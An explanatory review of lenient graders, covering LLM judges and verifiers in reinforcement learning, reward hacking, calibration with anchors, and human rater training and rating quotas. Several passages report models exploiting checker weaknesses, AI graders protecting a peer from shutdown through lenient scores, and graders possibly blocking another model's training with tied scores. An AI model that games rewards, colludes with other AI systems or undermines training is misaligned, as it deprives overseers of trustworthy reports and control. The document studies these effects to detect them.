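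Checkers based on language models are often more lenient than simple rules. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of checker errors. On one set of maths problems, a rule-based checker failed 10.4% of right answers and passed no wrong ones, while a language model failed 16.2% of right answers and passed 33.6% of wrong ones. Software tests can be lenient too. On 28.5% of the tasks sampled from a well-known coding benchmark, an attacker allowed repeated attempts found a wrong solution that passed. There are exceptions, including a maths reward model that passed 2.0% of wrong answers and failed 39.2% of right ones.

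*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed measurements of a lenient pass-fail grader. In the study, 14 language models wrote feedback to help school students fix 366 incorrect Python programs the students had written. The same models then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models, so the verdicts on that feedback could be checked against the experts' labels.

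Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most, 53.5%, but it accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback, the lowest share of any judge. Combining the judges by majority vote didn't help, catching only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. The study covers only one task, and its models are now old, so newer judges may do better.

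Overall accuracy hides this problem because only about 7.6% of the feedback was invalid. A judge that accepts 96% of valid items and catches 25% of invalid ones would be right about 91% of the time, slightly less often than a judge that accepts everything (92%).

Some of these false acceptances are due to poor judgment instead of leniency. A simple model assumes that a judge forms an impression of each item and accepts everything above a threshold, and that its impressions of valid and invalid items follow two bell curves of equal width. If the judge accepts 96% of valid items and 75% of invalid ones, the curves are only about 1.1 standard deviations apart, so it often can't tell good feedback from bad. But its threshold is also too low. With a threshold halfway between the curves, the same judge would accept about 70% of valid items and 30% of invalid ones, a gap of about 40 points instead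 of 21.

### What false acceptance does to a pass rate

False acceptance matters more when most answers are wrong. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 30 right, and the grader passes 96% of right answers and catches 25% of wrong ones. It passes about 29 of the 30 right answers and 52 or 53 of the 70 wrong ones:

pass rate = 0.30 × 0.96 + 0.70 × 0.75 = 0.81

A model that is right 30% of the time therefore has a pass rate of 81%, and almost two-thirds of the answers that pass are wrong. If the model improves until 60% of its answers are right, the pass rate rises only to 88%. Someone who knows the grader's two error rates can calculate the model's true accuracy from its pass rate.

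### Training on a lenient checker's verdicts

A model can still learn from this grader. On average, a right answer earns 0.96 and a wrong one 0.75. Subtracting the group mean removes the 0.75 they have in common and leaves an advantage of 0.21 for being right. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, call this difference J:

J = share of right answers passed − share of wrong answers passed

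In their mathematical model, training improves the AI when J is positive, does nothing on average when J is zero and makes the AI worse when J is negative. As long as J is positive, errors slow learning but don't change the final result. The slowdown can be large; by their formula, the push towards right answers in the example above is only about a quarter as strong as with a perfect checker.

A lenient checker also wastes more groups of answers. If the model writes eight answers per request and the checker's errors are independent, all eight pass 19% of the time, and those groups contribute nothing to training. With a perfect checker, only about 6% of groups would have eight identical verdicts.

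Rad and colleagues tested this by training a small model to write Python. One checker passed every correct program and 70% of incorrect ones, so it was about as lenient as the judges of student feedback. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, the model trained with it solved 14.6% of new problems, compared with 20.8% for a model trained with accurate tests. A strict checker with the same J, which passed no incorrect programs but failed 70% of correct ones, produced a model that solved 16.0%. This is weak evidence that leniency is worse than severity, because the gap between the two checkers is small and the theory predicts that the lenient one does better late in training.

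An error rate this high is realistic. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) examined a reward model that wrongly rewarded 53% of incorrect programs and failed 23% of correct ones, which gives a J of about 0.24.

Some experiments suggest that training can succeed despite large errors in grading. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) reversed every test result for a random 20% of groups, and their coding model finished within one percentage point of a model trained on accurate results. Reversing a group's results reverses all its advantages, so on average 80% − 20% = 60% of the learning signal remains. But the reversals failed correct programs as well as passing incorrect ones, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of leniency.

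Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with language models that predicted the test results. The best score during training was 0.900 with the real tests, 0.871 in a single run with a 30-billion-parameter model predicting the results, and 0.704 in a single run with a 4-billion-parameter one. Gupta and Joshi report that random errors in another study lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model and the set-up, so such errors can't safely be assumed to only slow learning down.

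### A lenient grader and an exploited one

Leniency is a property of the grader that researchers can measure on a fixed set of answers, whereas exploitation, or reward hacking, is a change in the model being trained, which learns to produce whatever the grader wrongly passes. The model can't learn to cause random mistakes, so a very lenient grader may be hard to exploit if its mistakes are random, while a strict grader with one predictable weakness can ruin the training.

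In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted such weaknesses in an otherwise accurate checker for arithmetic problems. In one version, the checker passed any answer that contained the word "python". The model learned to write what looked like Python code, followed by an invented output, and its accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a model trained without the error. When the checker instead passed any answer containing "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at about 64%. The model had added the word to mostly correct reasoning, and nearly every answer then passed, which left little training signal for further improvement.

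The outcome depended largely on how often the model already used the wording that triggered a pass, and on whether answers with that wording tended to be right. Frequency mattered because training can only reinforce what the model produces. Rewarding common wording led to collapse if the answers containing it tended to be wrong, and usually to a plateau if they tended to be right.

A checker's initial error rate was a poor guide to how much damage it did. Egashira and colleagues also tested a checker that accepted answers within a set range above or below the correct one. They then halved the range so that it accepted errors in only one direction. This stricter checker did more damage, probably because it taught the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

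Models can also learn to avoid a checker's severity. When a checker failed every answer written in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese. This delayed its progress but didn't prevent it, because answers still had to be right to pass.

Gupta and Joshi describe both patterns in checkers that nobody had deliberately sabotaged. In one case, a language-model judge tended to pass answers that only began like reasoning, and 94% of the trained model's outputs came to consist of just the words "Thought Process:". In another, incomplete software tests passed some wrong programs, which inflated the training reward by about 8 points. Accuracy on new problems barely changed, and the model didn't exploit the lenient tests, as false acceptances didn't grow over 800 training steps. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, so the balance between these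 patterns may differ in other model families.

A rise in reward doesn't show whether a model is learning or exploiting the checker's errors. Suppose a checker passes 50% of a model's answers and a fifth of those passes are wrong, so 40% of all answers are right. After more training, it passes 80%, but three-fifths of those passes are wrong. The reward has risen by 30 percentage points, while the share of right answers has fallen to 32%. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) show in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that this happens whenever the increase in the share of passes that are wrong outweighs the gain from passing more answers.

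They also prove that no program can detect false acceptances from the training record alone. A checker could give the same verdicts whether all the answers it passes are right or some are wrong, and the training record would be identical in both cases. The proof assumes there is no other information about which answers are right. A person who opens the passed answers and finds only "Thought Process:" has such information, so the result is a reason to read some of the answers.

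### Can a reward model have a purpose effect?

Many reward models take no instructions. A developer could add a sentence to the user's request explaining what the scores are for, but the reward model would treat it as part of the request. Every answer in the group would come with the same sentence, so if it raised all their scores equally, subtracting the group mean would remove the effect.

A language model used as a reward model could in principle show a purpose effect, because it may be told that its scores will train another model, or may infer this from its instructions. No published study appears to have tested for this effect. The closest evidence comes from Gupta and colleagues, whose safety judges became slightly more lenient on average when told that low scores would lead to retraining. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI judges for 12 biases,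 but not for an effect of the score's purpose.

Such graders do respond to other irrelevant information in the prompt. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) found that showing a grader an earlier score changes its rating. The study tried an explicit warning and step-by-step reasoning in one case, and neither reduced the effect.

A two-purpose test of a reward model would need to measure more than the average score. If mentioning training raised every score by half a point, the effect size d could be large, but the trained model would be the same. The researcher should also count how many pairs of answers change order and how many scores become tied, and, for a pass-fail grader, measure how J changes. If the judge in the bell-curve example became more lenient by 0.1 standard deviations, roughly the shift in safety judges' verdicts on borderline responses, J would fall only from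 0.21 to 0.19.

If a grader has preferences about the model in training, it could prevent training from changing that model by giving all of the model's answers the same score, high or low. To check for this, a researcher could compare how often the grader gives tied scores when told that the scores will be used for training and when told that they won't.

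## Rater training, accountability and calibration

Rater training makes people more accurate mainly by improving their skill, but managers who inflate official ratings often know that the ratings are too high. Making raters answer for their scores affects their motives, but it can raise ratings as well as lower them. For AI graders, the best-tested remedy is to compare their scores with trusted human scores and correct for the difference.

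### Warning raters about leniency

In *rater error training*, the oldest method, trainers describe common mistakes such as leniency and ask raters to avoid them. Some trainers also showed raters lopsided sets of scores and had them name the errors. According to McNeal, this often led raters to force their own scores into an "ideal" distribution, which sometimes made the scores less accurate, so Latham (1986) and others recommended that trainers only explain the errors.

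The simpler version reduces leniency a little. Woehr and Huffcutt's 1994 meta-analysis, *Rater training for performance appraisal*, found an effect of d = 0.21 for trained raters compared with untrained ones. It measured leniency by how far ratings clustered at the high end of the scale, so the result shows that warned raters gave fewer high scores, but not that their scores were more accurate.

Suppose four employees deserve ratings of 3, 4, 4 and 5 on a scale of 1 to 5. A lenient manager gives them 4, 4, 5 and 5, which is half a point too high on average. After a warning about leniency, she gives them 2, 3, 3 and 4. Every rating is now a full point too low, but her average is 3, the midpoint of the scale, so a researcher who compares averages with the midpoint would call her unbiased.

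Murphy and Balzer's meta-analysis, *Rater Errors and Rating Accuracy* (1989), covered 10 studies with 1,096 people. It found an average correlation of 0.05 between measures of rater error, such as leniency and range restriction, and measures of accuracy. The error measures are therefore almost useless for judging how accurate a rater is. The problem lies more with the measures than with the concept of leniency, since a rater who scores work above what it deserves is inaccurate by definition. *Performance management and assessment*, a review of research and practice, warns that personnel managers may still wrongly believe that teaching raters to recognise errors makes them more accurate.

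### Frame-of-reference training, step by step

Bernardin and Buckley proposed *frame-of-reference training* in 1981 because error training had produced inconsistent results, according to *Beyond rating accuracy* (2024). Frame-of-reference training teaches raters a shared standard, which they often lack, instead of a list of mistakes to avoid. McNeal describes a study by Borman (1987), who asked 25 US military officers what separates good from bad non-commissioned officers. The 25 officers agreed on some criteria but differed considerably on others, and on how much each mattered.

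The details vary, but most programmes have four steps:

1. The trainer explains which aspects of the job the raters will score.
2. She gives examples of behaviour at each level. In a call centre, a 2 for customer service might mean answering the question but ignoring the complaint behind it, and a 4 might mean settling both.
3. The raters practise on prepared cases, such as written descriptions or videos.
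4. The trainer compares each practice rating with a "true score" and explains the difference. The raters then try again, often for several rounds.

The true score is the standard the organisation endorses. Researchers usually get it from experts, so in these trials an accurate rater is one who agrees with the experts. Training seems to work partly by helping raters remember what they saw. It gives them a clearer idea of what a 2 or a 4 looks like, and McNeal cites experiments in which this helped them recall relevant behaviour and base their ratings on it.

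Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012), in *Rater training revisited*, updated the 1994 meta-analysis with more than four times as many studies. McNeal gives the results of both for frame-of-reference training:

| What the trials measured | Review | d | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy of ratings | 1994 | 0.83 | 6 |
| Leniency (ratings piled up at the top) | 1994 | 0.15 | 3 |
| Right average level across everyone rated | 2012 | 0.41 | 21 |
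| Right differences between people | 2012 | 0.45 | 20 |
| Right average for each aspect of the job | 2012 | 0.49 | 18 |
| Right strengths and weaknesses for each person | 2012 | 0.44 | 28 |
| Accurate recall of behaviour | 2012 | 0.88 | 9 |

The figure of 0.41 matters most for inflation because it concerns whether a rater's scores are too high or too low overall. If accuracy follows a bell curve, it means that a random trained rater judges the overall level more accurately than a random untrained one about 61% of the time. It does not mean that training lowers ratings by 0.41 standard deviations, so it can't be subtracted from the average purpose effect of 0.25, which is in different units.

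The older estimate of 0.83 came from only six studies and a different measure of accuracy, so the later figures are a better guide, though they may also be too high. *Rater training*, a 2017 experiment, notes that earlier trials lacked rigorous control groups, which made it easy for training to look effective. It found that repeated practice ratings improve accuracy, so some of the benefit credited to the shared standard may come from practice.

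*Frame of reference rater training issues* reports that trained raters could still be more accurate after a two-week delay, but an annual appraisal requires a manager to remember the standard for much longer.

### Training doesn't remove the motive

The main objection to training as a remedy is that inflation under high stakes comes mostly from raters' motives. The Miami principals who privately gave a teacher a 1 had already recognised weak teaching, and training them to see it more clearly would not have made it easier to report on the official form.

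In the simple model of a rater's choice, the best rating is r = q + sb, where q is the true quality of the work and sb is the inflation due to the stakes. Training improves the rater's estimate of q but does not change sb, so if the stakes add 0.2 points before training, they still add 0.2 points afterward.

Training should help more if raters inflate because they are unsure. Golman and Bhatia's manager, for example, would add 3.0 points instead of 5.1 if training halved the errors in her impressions. McNeal describes a 2016 study by Bernardin and colleagues of 125 managers in retail stores, in which those who were better at managing performance also gave ratings closer to the right level. This is some indirect evidence that skill matters in real workplaces too, but better managers may differ in their motives as well as their skill.

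The trials don't show how much of the training's effect remains when ratings have consequences, because most of them used prepared cases and nobody's pay depended on the result. A student who learns to spot poor work in a video might still rate it too highly if an accurate rating would cost a colleague his bonus. Field trials in which trained managers' ratings decided pay or jobs seem to be rare.

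A company could fairly easily test whether training reduces inflation or only improves skill. It would train a random half of its managers, then collect a confidential and an official rating of each employee. If training improves only skill, the trained managers' confidential ratings should be more accurate than the untrained managers', but the gap between confidential and official ratings should be the same in both groups. A smaller gap among the trained managers would show that training also reduces inflation.

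### Accountability depends on the audience

Accountability means that a rater expects to have to justify her ratings to someone. In *Effects of Rater Accountability on the Accuracy and the Favorability of Performance Ratings*, Mero and Motowidlo (1995) had 247 students watch videos of four imaginary subordinates in two sessions over two weeks. The researchers set each subordinate's true performance by varying the mix of good and bad episodes. Students who had to justify their ratings in writing to the experimenter rated more accurately.

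In another condition, the researchers told students that their subordinates' earlier ratings had been too low. Students who had to justify their ratings then gave higher ones than students who didn't. Accountability made them more responsive to what they thought the audience wanted.

Accountability can also push ratings down. In *The social context of accountability*, 191 women rated an interviewer's performance. Some expected feedback on their reasons and others expected a reward for accuracy, and half the women heard that a supervisor had rated the interviewer poorly. Raters who were accountable and knew the supervisor's view gave ratings that were lower than the others' and further from the right level. A promised reward for accuracy apparently did not protect them from the supervisor's influence.

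*Making raters more accountable for their performance ratings* (1993) explains this using earlier work by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. People tend to move towards their audience's view when they know what it is. Otherwise, they can't take this shortcut and tend to think harder about the evidence.

The model of the rater's choice can include an audience. Suppose the rater believes that the audience wants a rating of v, and that disappointing it costs her more the further she is from v. If a is how much she cares about the audience, her payoff is

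payoff = s × b × r − ½ × (r − q)² − ½ × a × (r − v)²

and her best rating is

r = (q + sb + av) / (1 + a)

Suppose an employee deserves a 3 and the stakes alone would add 0.2 points to the rating. If accountability has strength a = 1 and the audience wants the correct rating, the rater gives 3.1, so accountability halves the inflation. If the audience wants a 4, she gives 3.6, and if it wants a 2, she gives 2.6. Greater accountability (a larger a) therefore makes the rating more or less accurate depending on v, the rating the audience wants.

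In *Obliterating rating distortions*, Ikramullah, Khalil and colleagues (2022) found that accountable raters did not inflate a poor performer's ratings or deflate a good one's. They showed 110 students videos of the two performers, varied the purpose of the rating and the raters' accountability, and used ratings by 10 senior managers as the standard.

All three experiments used simulated appraisals. In a company, a manager usually answers to the employee, who will see the rating, and to a boss who may want the department to look good. Both probably want high ratings. The evidence suggests an employer should instead have managers justify their ratings to someone who has no stake in the result and doesn't reveal what ratings they expect.

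### Changing the form or adjusting the scores

Researchers spent decades looking for a rating form that would make raters more accurate, with little success. McNeal quotes Bernardin's 1977 conclusion that "nothing conclusive can be said" about which form is best. In 1980, Landy and Farr called for a moratorium on research into rating forms, and most researchers complied. Their criticism applied to forms on which a manager scores each person separately, not to methods that compare people with each other. Forced-choice forms should, in theory, be better at preventing deliberate inflation because they hide which answers earn points, but the evidence for them is limited.

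Another approach is to adjust scores afterwards instead of trying to change how raters score. Ford suggested in 1931 that employers adjust every manager's ratings to have the same average and spread. Later methods are more sophisticated, and McNeal cites a comparison by Houston, Raymond and Svec (1991) in which all three methods tested made ratings more accurate. Raters' leniency is fairly stable, so corrections calculated from one group of people can also improve the same raters' scores for a new group, as Raymond and colleagues (2011) found.

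Employers have rarely adopted these corrections. Many of the corrections assume that every manager's team is equally good. A manager who learns that the company will subtract half a point from her ratings can also add another half point beforehand.

### Calibrating an AI grader with scored examples

Trusted humans have already scored the items in an anchor set, so using one doesn't require assuming that every group is equally good. Sunkavalli tested this on the Brazilian practice essays. He compared each model's scores with human scores on up to 100 anchors, then corrected the model's scores on other essays. He decided on these tests after collecting the main data, so they are more exploratory than the rest of his audit.

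The table shows the results with 100 anchors. The typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is an average across the models, and the last two columns are for Nova Lite with a pass mark of 600:

| Correction | Typical error, out of 1,000 | Essays wrongly failed | Essays wrongly passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 191 | 56% | 1% |
| Add a constant | 160 | 10% | 16% |
| Add a constant and stretch the scale | 154 | 10% | 16% |
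| Match the whole distribution of scores | 178 | 14% | 14% |

Adding a constant cut wrong decisions from 57% of all essays to 26%. Sunkavalli concludes that even after calibration, none of the models should decide on its own who passes.

The correction also made false acceptances much more common, because it raised every score, including those of essays that deserved to fail. That may be a worthwhile trade-off for a practice exam, but it could make matters worse for a safety judge, where a wrong pass can do more harm than a wrong fail. In that case, the organisation should set the pass mark according to how much harm each kind of mistake does, rather than only matching the human average.

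Calibration removes only the part of the error that is common to all essays. It lowered the typical error from 191 to 160, which leaves about 70% of the average squared error. Some of that comes from noise in the human scores, and some from the models' disagreement with humans about which essays are better. Shifting every score by a constant also can't correct a model that is lenient with weak essays and harsh with strong ones. The most flexible method could in principle do so, but it did worse on new essays, probably because it fitted chance patterns in the 100 anchors.

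Using ten anchors reduced the typical error to 167, more than three-quarters of the improvement achieved with 100. Averaging repeated scores from the same model can't replace anchors, because it makes the score steadier but just as harsh.

Calibration also has to be repeated whenever the model changes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave scores 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5 did, and recalibrating it on 100 essays removed almost all of that gap on average. In a single deployment, the correction would usually be within 13 points of the right value.

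### Correcting a pass rate

For a grader that only passes or fails answers, someone who knows its two error rates can work backwards from the pass rate:

true rate = (observed pass rate + share of wrong answers caught − 1) / (share of right answers passed + share of wrong answers caught − 1)

The earlier example had a grader that passed 96% of right answers and caught 25% of wrong ones. It passed 81.3% of a model's answers, or 81% after rounding. The formula gives

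(0.813 + 0.25 − 1) / (0.96 + 0.25 − 1) = 0.063 / 0.21 = 0.30

which recovers the true rate of 30%. The 0.21 is Rad and colleagues' J.

A small J makes the correction sensitive to errors. Dividing by 0.21 multiplies any error in the pass rate by almost five. For the same pass rate, assuming that graders catch 20% of wrong answers instead of 25% would give a true rate of 8%, and assuming 30% would give 43%. Measuring that share to within 5 points takes about 290 wrong answers labelled by humans. If only 7.6% of answers are wrong, humans would have to label about 3,800 answers to find that many.

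Jain and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this correction. Each of the 14 models had judged the feedback from all 14, which gave 196 pass rates. The researchers looked for the 14 true pass rates and 28 judge error rates that best fit these results, and used human labels for some models' feedback to keep the solution realistic.

Without human labels, the largest error in the estimated true rates was 15.8 points. Judges that are all lenient agree with each other, so their agreement can't reveal the leniency. With labels for five of the six models humans had checked, the estimate for the sixth was off by 1.2 points on average.

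That figure looks less impressive next to a simple guess. The six models' true rates were similar, mostly around 93%, so guessing each model's rate from the average of the other five would have been off by only 2.3 points. The correction roughly halved that error. The labelled sample was small compared with the full set, but checking one model's feedback still took around 40 hours of human work.

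Jain and colleagues also tried a stricter voting rule that rejected feedback if at least four of the 14 judges rejected it. This caught 30.9% of the invalid feedback, compared with 19.2% for a majority vote, and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. No voting rule could have caught all the invalid feedback, because more than a quarter of it was accepted by all 14 judges.

The correction estimates how many passed answers are wrong, but doesn't identify which ones. It can therefore help a developer compare two models, but it can't help a teacher check whether one student's feedback is valid.

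### Telling the grader to be fair

Telling an AI grader to be strict is the closest equivalent of error training, and it can also reduce accuracy, as it did for most of the AI exam graders that Habibullah and colleagues tested. Giving the grader example papers for each score is more like frame-of-reference training, but GPT-5-mini still overrated weak papers when its prompt included such examples.

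Betley and colleagues had Claude Code and Codex choose between answers labelled with model names, with nothing at stake. An instruction to be fair worked for Claude Code but not for Codex. In the betting task, which did have stakes, several models favoured the good cause although the user had asked for accuracy. Asking for accuracy is therefore a weak safeguard when a model prefers one outcome.

Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, propose adjusting the scores instead of the instructions. They first measure how much a judge's scores move when something irrelevant changes, such as the formatting of an answer. They then pull all the scores towards a central value and add random noise, which mathematically guarantees that such a change will rarely move the scores by more than a chosen limit. In tests with four judges on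 a 500-question benchmark, the adjusted scores correlated with the original ones at 0.61 to 0.99.

The guarantee covers the bias that someone has measured, and other biases only if their effect is no larger. Feuer and colleagues tested formatting and inconsistent use of the grading criteria, not stakes. A sentence about consequences could replace the formatting change, but the method would not remove the resulting leniency. The method pulls scores closer together, so halving a one-point shift also halves the real differences between answers, and the shift remains as large relative to the spread of the scores.

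### Hiding the stakes

If a grader changes its scores when it reads about consequences, the obvious remedy is to leave them out of its prompt. For the safety judges that Gupta and colleagues studied, this would undo an average verdict shift of 1.6 points towards "safe", although the study used its neutral prompt as a baseline and didn't test it as a remedy. In the experiment with model names, both coding agents became unbiased when they no longer loaded the names, which offers some support for this remedy, though the bias was of a different kind.

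Hiding the stakes is easier with an AI grader than with a manager, who knows that ratings affect pay. One program can send the work to the grader and another can apply the pass mark, so the grader needs no information about what a low score leads to. An organisation that wants stricter standards for a wide release can raise the pass mark instead of telling the grader about the release.

But a grader can work out the stakes on its own. An AI agent with access to company files may come across the shutdown rule, as in the scenarios where agents reviewed their colleagues. A safety judge might infer from the policy and the kind of requests that it is part of a pre-release test. Telling the grader that nothing depends on its verdict would be a stronger measure, but that statement would often be false, and a model that had learned this might discount it.

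### Why a calibrated grader may still shift

Calibration corrects for how the grader behaved during calibration, so the correction may be wrong if stakes are mentioned with the real work but weren't mentioned with the anchors. Even a change of wording can matter, as Weng and colleagues found for safety policies. In Sunkavalli's audit, a paraphrase of the English grading instructions considerably changed which models were harshest, though a Portuguese paraphrase changed little.

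A shift as small as 0.1 standard deviations, roughly the shift in safety judges' verdicts on borderline responses, can spoil the correction. If mentioning a shutdown made the grader with a J of 0.21 that much more lenient, it would pass 83.7% of the answers instead of 81.3% under the bell-curve model. Someone who applied the old error rates would then estimate that 41% of the answers were right, when the true figure was still 30%.

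The safest approach is to calibrate the grader with the exact instructions it will have in use, including any mention of consequences, and to mix fresh, unmarked anchors into the real work. If the grader's scores on the anchors change, its scores on the other items have probably changed too. Sunkavalli's results suggest how many anchors are needed. Scoring the same 20 essays before and after an update was usually enough to detect four of the five changes between model versions. The smallest change, 19 points or about 0.1 standard deviations, needed about 100 essays.

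Anchors can still fail to reveal leniency that depends on whose work the grader is judging. An agent that protects a colleague from shutdown may mark a stranger's work accurately, so its scores on the anchors would look fine. To catch this, a researcher would have to present some anchors as that colleague's work, with the same history and threat of shutdown.

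## Forced distributions and ranking

An employer that can't change its managers' motives can still restrict the ratings they give. A *forced distribution* fixes or caps the share of people who may receive each rating. Suppose a company requires every department to give 20% of its staff a 5, 70% a 3 and 10% a 1. The average rating is then always

0.20 × 5 + 0.70 × 3 + 0.10 × 1 = 3.2

however generous the managers feel and whatever depends on the ratings.

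A cap leaves managers more freedom because it limits only the high ratings. If at most 40% of staff may get a 4 or a 5, a manager can still give that whole 40% a 5 and everyone else a 3, for an average of 3.8.

A rating quota is better judged by whether the right people get the high and low ratings, and by whether staff work better or worse as a result, than by whether ratings drop. Managers could meet the quota by picking names at random, so a drop doesn't show that ratings have become more accurate.

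If a manager inflates everyone's rating by the same amount, ranking her staff removes the inflation. Ranking doesn't remove favouritism, and could make it more important, because a manager who can't be generous to everyone has to choose whom to help. She might give her only top rating to the person who most needs a raise, or let her staff take turns receiving it.

A quota also can't make a supervisor a better judge of performance. Two supervisors' administrative ratings of the same employee correlate at about 0.45, which implies that one supervisor's rating would correlate at about 0.67 with the average of many supervisors' ratings. If ratings follow a bell curve, only 44% of the people one supervisor puts in the bottom tenth would also be in the bottom tenth by that average. Averaging two supervisors' ratings would raise the figure to about 55%.

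### Quotas in small teams

Even a perfect rater makes mistakes under a quota if the team is small. Suppose 10% of a company's staff perform poorly and every team of ten has to fail one person. The chance that a team has no poor performers is 0.9 to the tenth power, or 35%. Those teams have to fail someone adequate. Another 26% of teams have two or more poor performers but can fail only one, so the quota fits 39% of teams.

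The problem shrinks when the company applies the same quota to larger groups:

| Group size | People the group must fail | Share of them who are adequate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 35% |
| 100 | 10 | 12% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 4% |

These figures assume that poor performers are spread across teams at random. A manager who has hired well, or has already dismissed her weakest staff, is more likely to have nobody who deserves a failing rating. A quota lowers her team's ratings just as it lowers a lenient manager's.

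Using larger groups also has a drawback, because somebody has to compare people who work for different managers. Companies often do this in calibration meetings, where each manager knows only her own staff well and a persuasive manager may win more high ratings for her team. Adler and colleagues cite an estimate that managers spend about 210 hours a year on appraisal, including goal-setting, reviews and often calibration meetings.

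### Output and sabotage

Forced distributions can make people work harder. In *Performance Appraisals and the Impact of Forced Distribution*, Berger, Harbring and Sliwka (2013) had supervisors in a laboratory rate workers on a real task, and each worker's bonus depended on the rating. Some supervisors could give any ratings, while others had to give their workers different ratings. Output was about 6% to 12% higher under the forced distribution.

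The likely reason is that extra work hardly affects the bonus when nearly everyone gets a high rating. Workers also produced more in later rounds when supervisors chose to differentiate without being forced, which suggests that the benefit comes more from differences in ratings than from forcing supervisors to make them. That comparison is weaker, though, because supervisors who choose to differentiate may also differ from the others in other ways.

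The benefit was less clear among people who had already worked under the unrestricted system. Most employers who introduce a quota have staff with that experience, so they may see less than the 6% to 12% benefit.

When Berger and colleagues gave workers a simple way to sabotage each other, the forced distribution did more harm than good. If places at the top are limited, taking a point away from a rival helps a worker as much as earning one herself. Salespeople with separate territories may have few chances to do this, but in an office where people depend on each other for information, a worker can hurt a rival just by not helping.

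Loberg, Nueesch and Foege (2021) knew of no other study that had compared a forced distribution with differences that supervisors chose freely. The case for higher output therefore depends largely on one laboratory experiment, which doesn't show whether the ratings became more accurate. Pull and Glökler (2020) concluded from a field study that forced distributions might make employees less cooperative.

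### Raters find quotas unfair

Raters tend to dislike forced distributions. In two experiments reported in *Rater Reactions to Forced Distribution Rating Systems*, Bull, Schleicher and Green (2008) found that raters considered a forced distribution harder to use and less fair than an ordinary rating scale. Raters considered it even harder and less fair when the ratings had an administrative purpose, and when the people they were rating performed at similar levels.

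Employers usually introduce quotas because pay or jobs depend on the ratings, which is also when raters object to quotas most. Their objection to ranking similar people seems reasonable, since a small error can decide who gets the bonus. But the experiments measured how raters felt, which is weak evidence of whether their ratings were wrong or how the employees would have reacted.

### Dismissing the lowest-rated staff every year

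Some companies go further and dismiss a fixed share of their lowest-rated staff each year, a practice known as "rank and yank". Scullen, Bergey and Aiman-Smith (2005) simulated it on a computer and found, according to a press release on Newswise, that it can improve a workforce but that the benefits diminish over time.

Replacing the lowest-ranked staff every year should raise average ability by less each time. Suppose ability follows a bell curve, and each year a company identifies its worst 10% perfectly and replaces them with recruits who are as good on average as the original staff. Average ability rises by 0.18 standard deviations in the first year, 0.11 in the second, 0.07 in the fifth and 0.04 in the tenth. The gains shrink because the average ability of the remaining staff rises while that of the recruits stays the same. By the ninth year, the bottom tenth includes people who are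 as good as the average recruit.

Less accurate ratings reduce the gain. If the company relies on one supervisor's rating, with the correlation of 0.67 above, the first-year improvement falls from 0.18 to 0.12.

*Who is attracted to an organisation using a forced distribution performance management system?* notes that the improvement Scullen and colleagues found depended largely on voluntary turnover. If the system drives good employees away, the company has to replace them with average recruits and loses part of what it gained.

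A gentler version, which puts poor performers on probation before dismissing them, might avoid some of this. *A new hope for rank and yank* simulated such systems and found that they kept some of the gains. They could also seem fairer and so persuade more people to stay. But a simulation only works out the consequences of its assumptions, so only a study of real employees can show whether probation makes them feel better about the system.

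### The US government's cap on high ratings

In October 2025, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets personnel rules for US federal agencies, lifted the ban on forced distributions in senior executives' ratings. OPM's director, Kupor (2025), argued in *Issuance of Regulations on Assuring Responsive and Accountable Federal Executive Management* that the vast majority of executives were getting the top two ratings. He required agencies with five or more career executives to give those ratings to no more than 30% of those executives.

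A 30% cap allows only one high rating in an agency with five executives, because 30% of five is 1.5. If 30% of all executives deserve a high rating, about 47% of agencies that size will have at least two who do. Agencies with fewer than five executives are exempt, and the president can waive the cap.

OPM lifted the ban for most other staff on August 6, 2026. The same rules ended the automatic review of the lowest rating and, as Kupor (2026) explains in *Issuance of Regulations on Performance Appraisal for General Schedule*, employees' right to challenge a rating through a grievance. A manager who gives an unfairly low rating is therefore less likely to have to justify it. However, the distribution applies only to the top two rating levels, according to FedManager's *Federal Employee Performance Ratings Get Major Overhaul Under New OPM Rule*, so managers can meet it without failing anyone.

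OPM first suggested giving about 10% of staff a Level 5 and 20% a Level 4, according to FedManager's *OPM Says New Performance Rating Rules Apply to Current Evaluation Cycle*. The actual limit for the fiscal year that ended in September 2026 was looser. NASA told its staff in a memo that no more than 40% could get a Level 4 or 5, with executives counted separately (Cowing, 2026, *NASA FY26 Performance Expectations and Standards*). The limit for executives therefore seems to have risen from 30% to 40%.

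The cap is a large change from earlier practice. In 2024, 43% of staff below the senior level got a Level 5. Federal Pension Advisors' *Federal Employee Performance Review Changes 2026*, a less reliable source, reports that between 2022 and 2024 nearly two-thirds got a Level 4 or 5 and 0.6% got below Level 3. These figures imply an average rating of about 4.1. The highest possible average under the cap is 3.8, so the average will fall by at least 0.3 points even if nobody's work or judgment changes.

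Agencies differ on how closely to tie awards to ratings. Federal News Network's *OPM sets 40% cap on high performance ratings for federal employees* (2026) reports that OPM expects bigger bonuses for the smaller group at the top, which would raise the stakes of each high rating. NASA is instead spending its whole awards budget for non-executive staff on rewards for particular achievements, leaving the annual rating more for development. If high stakes cause inflation, NASA's managers should have less reason to inflate ratings.

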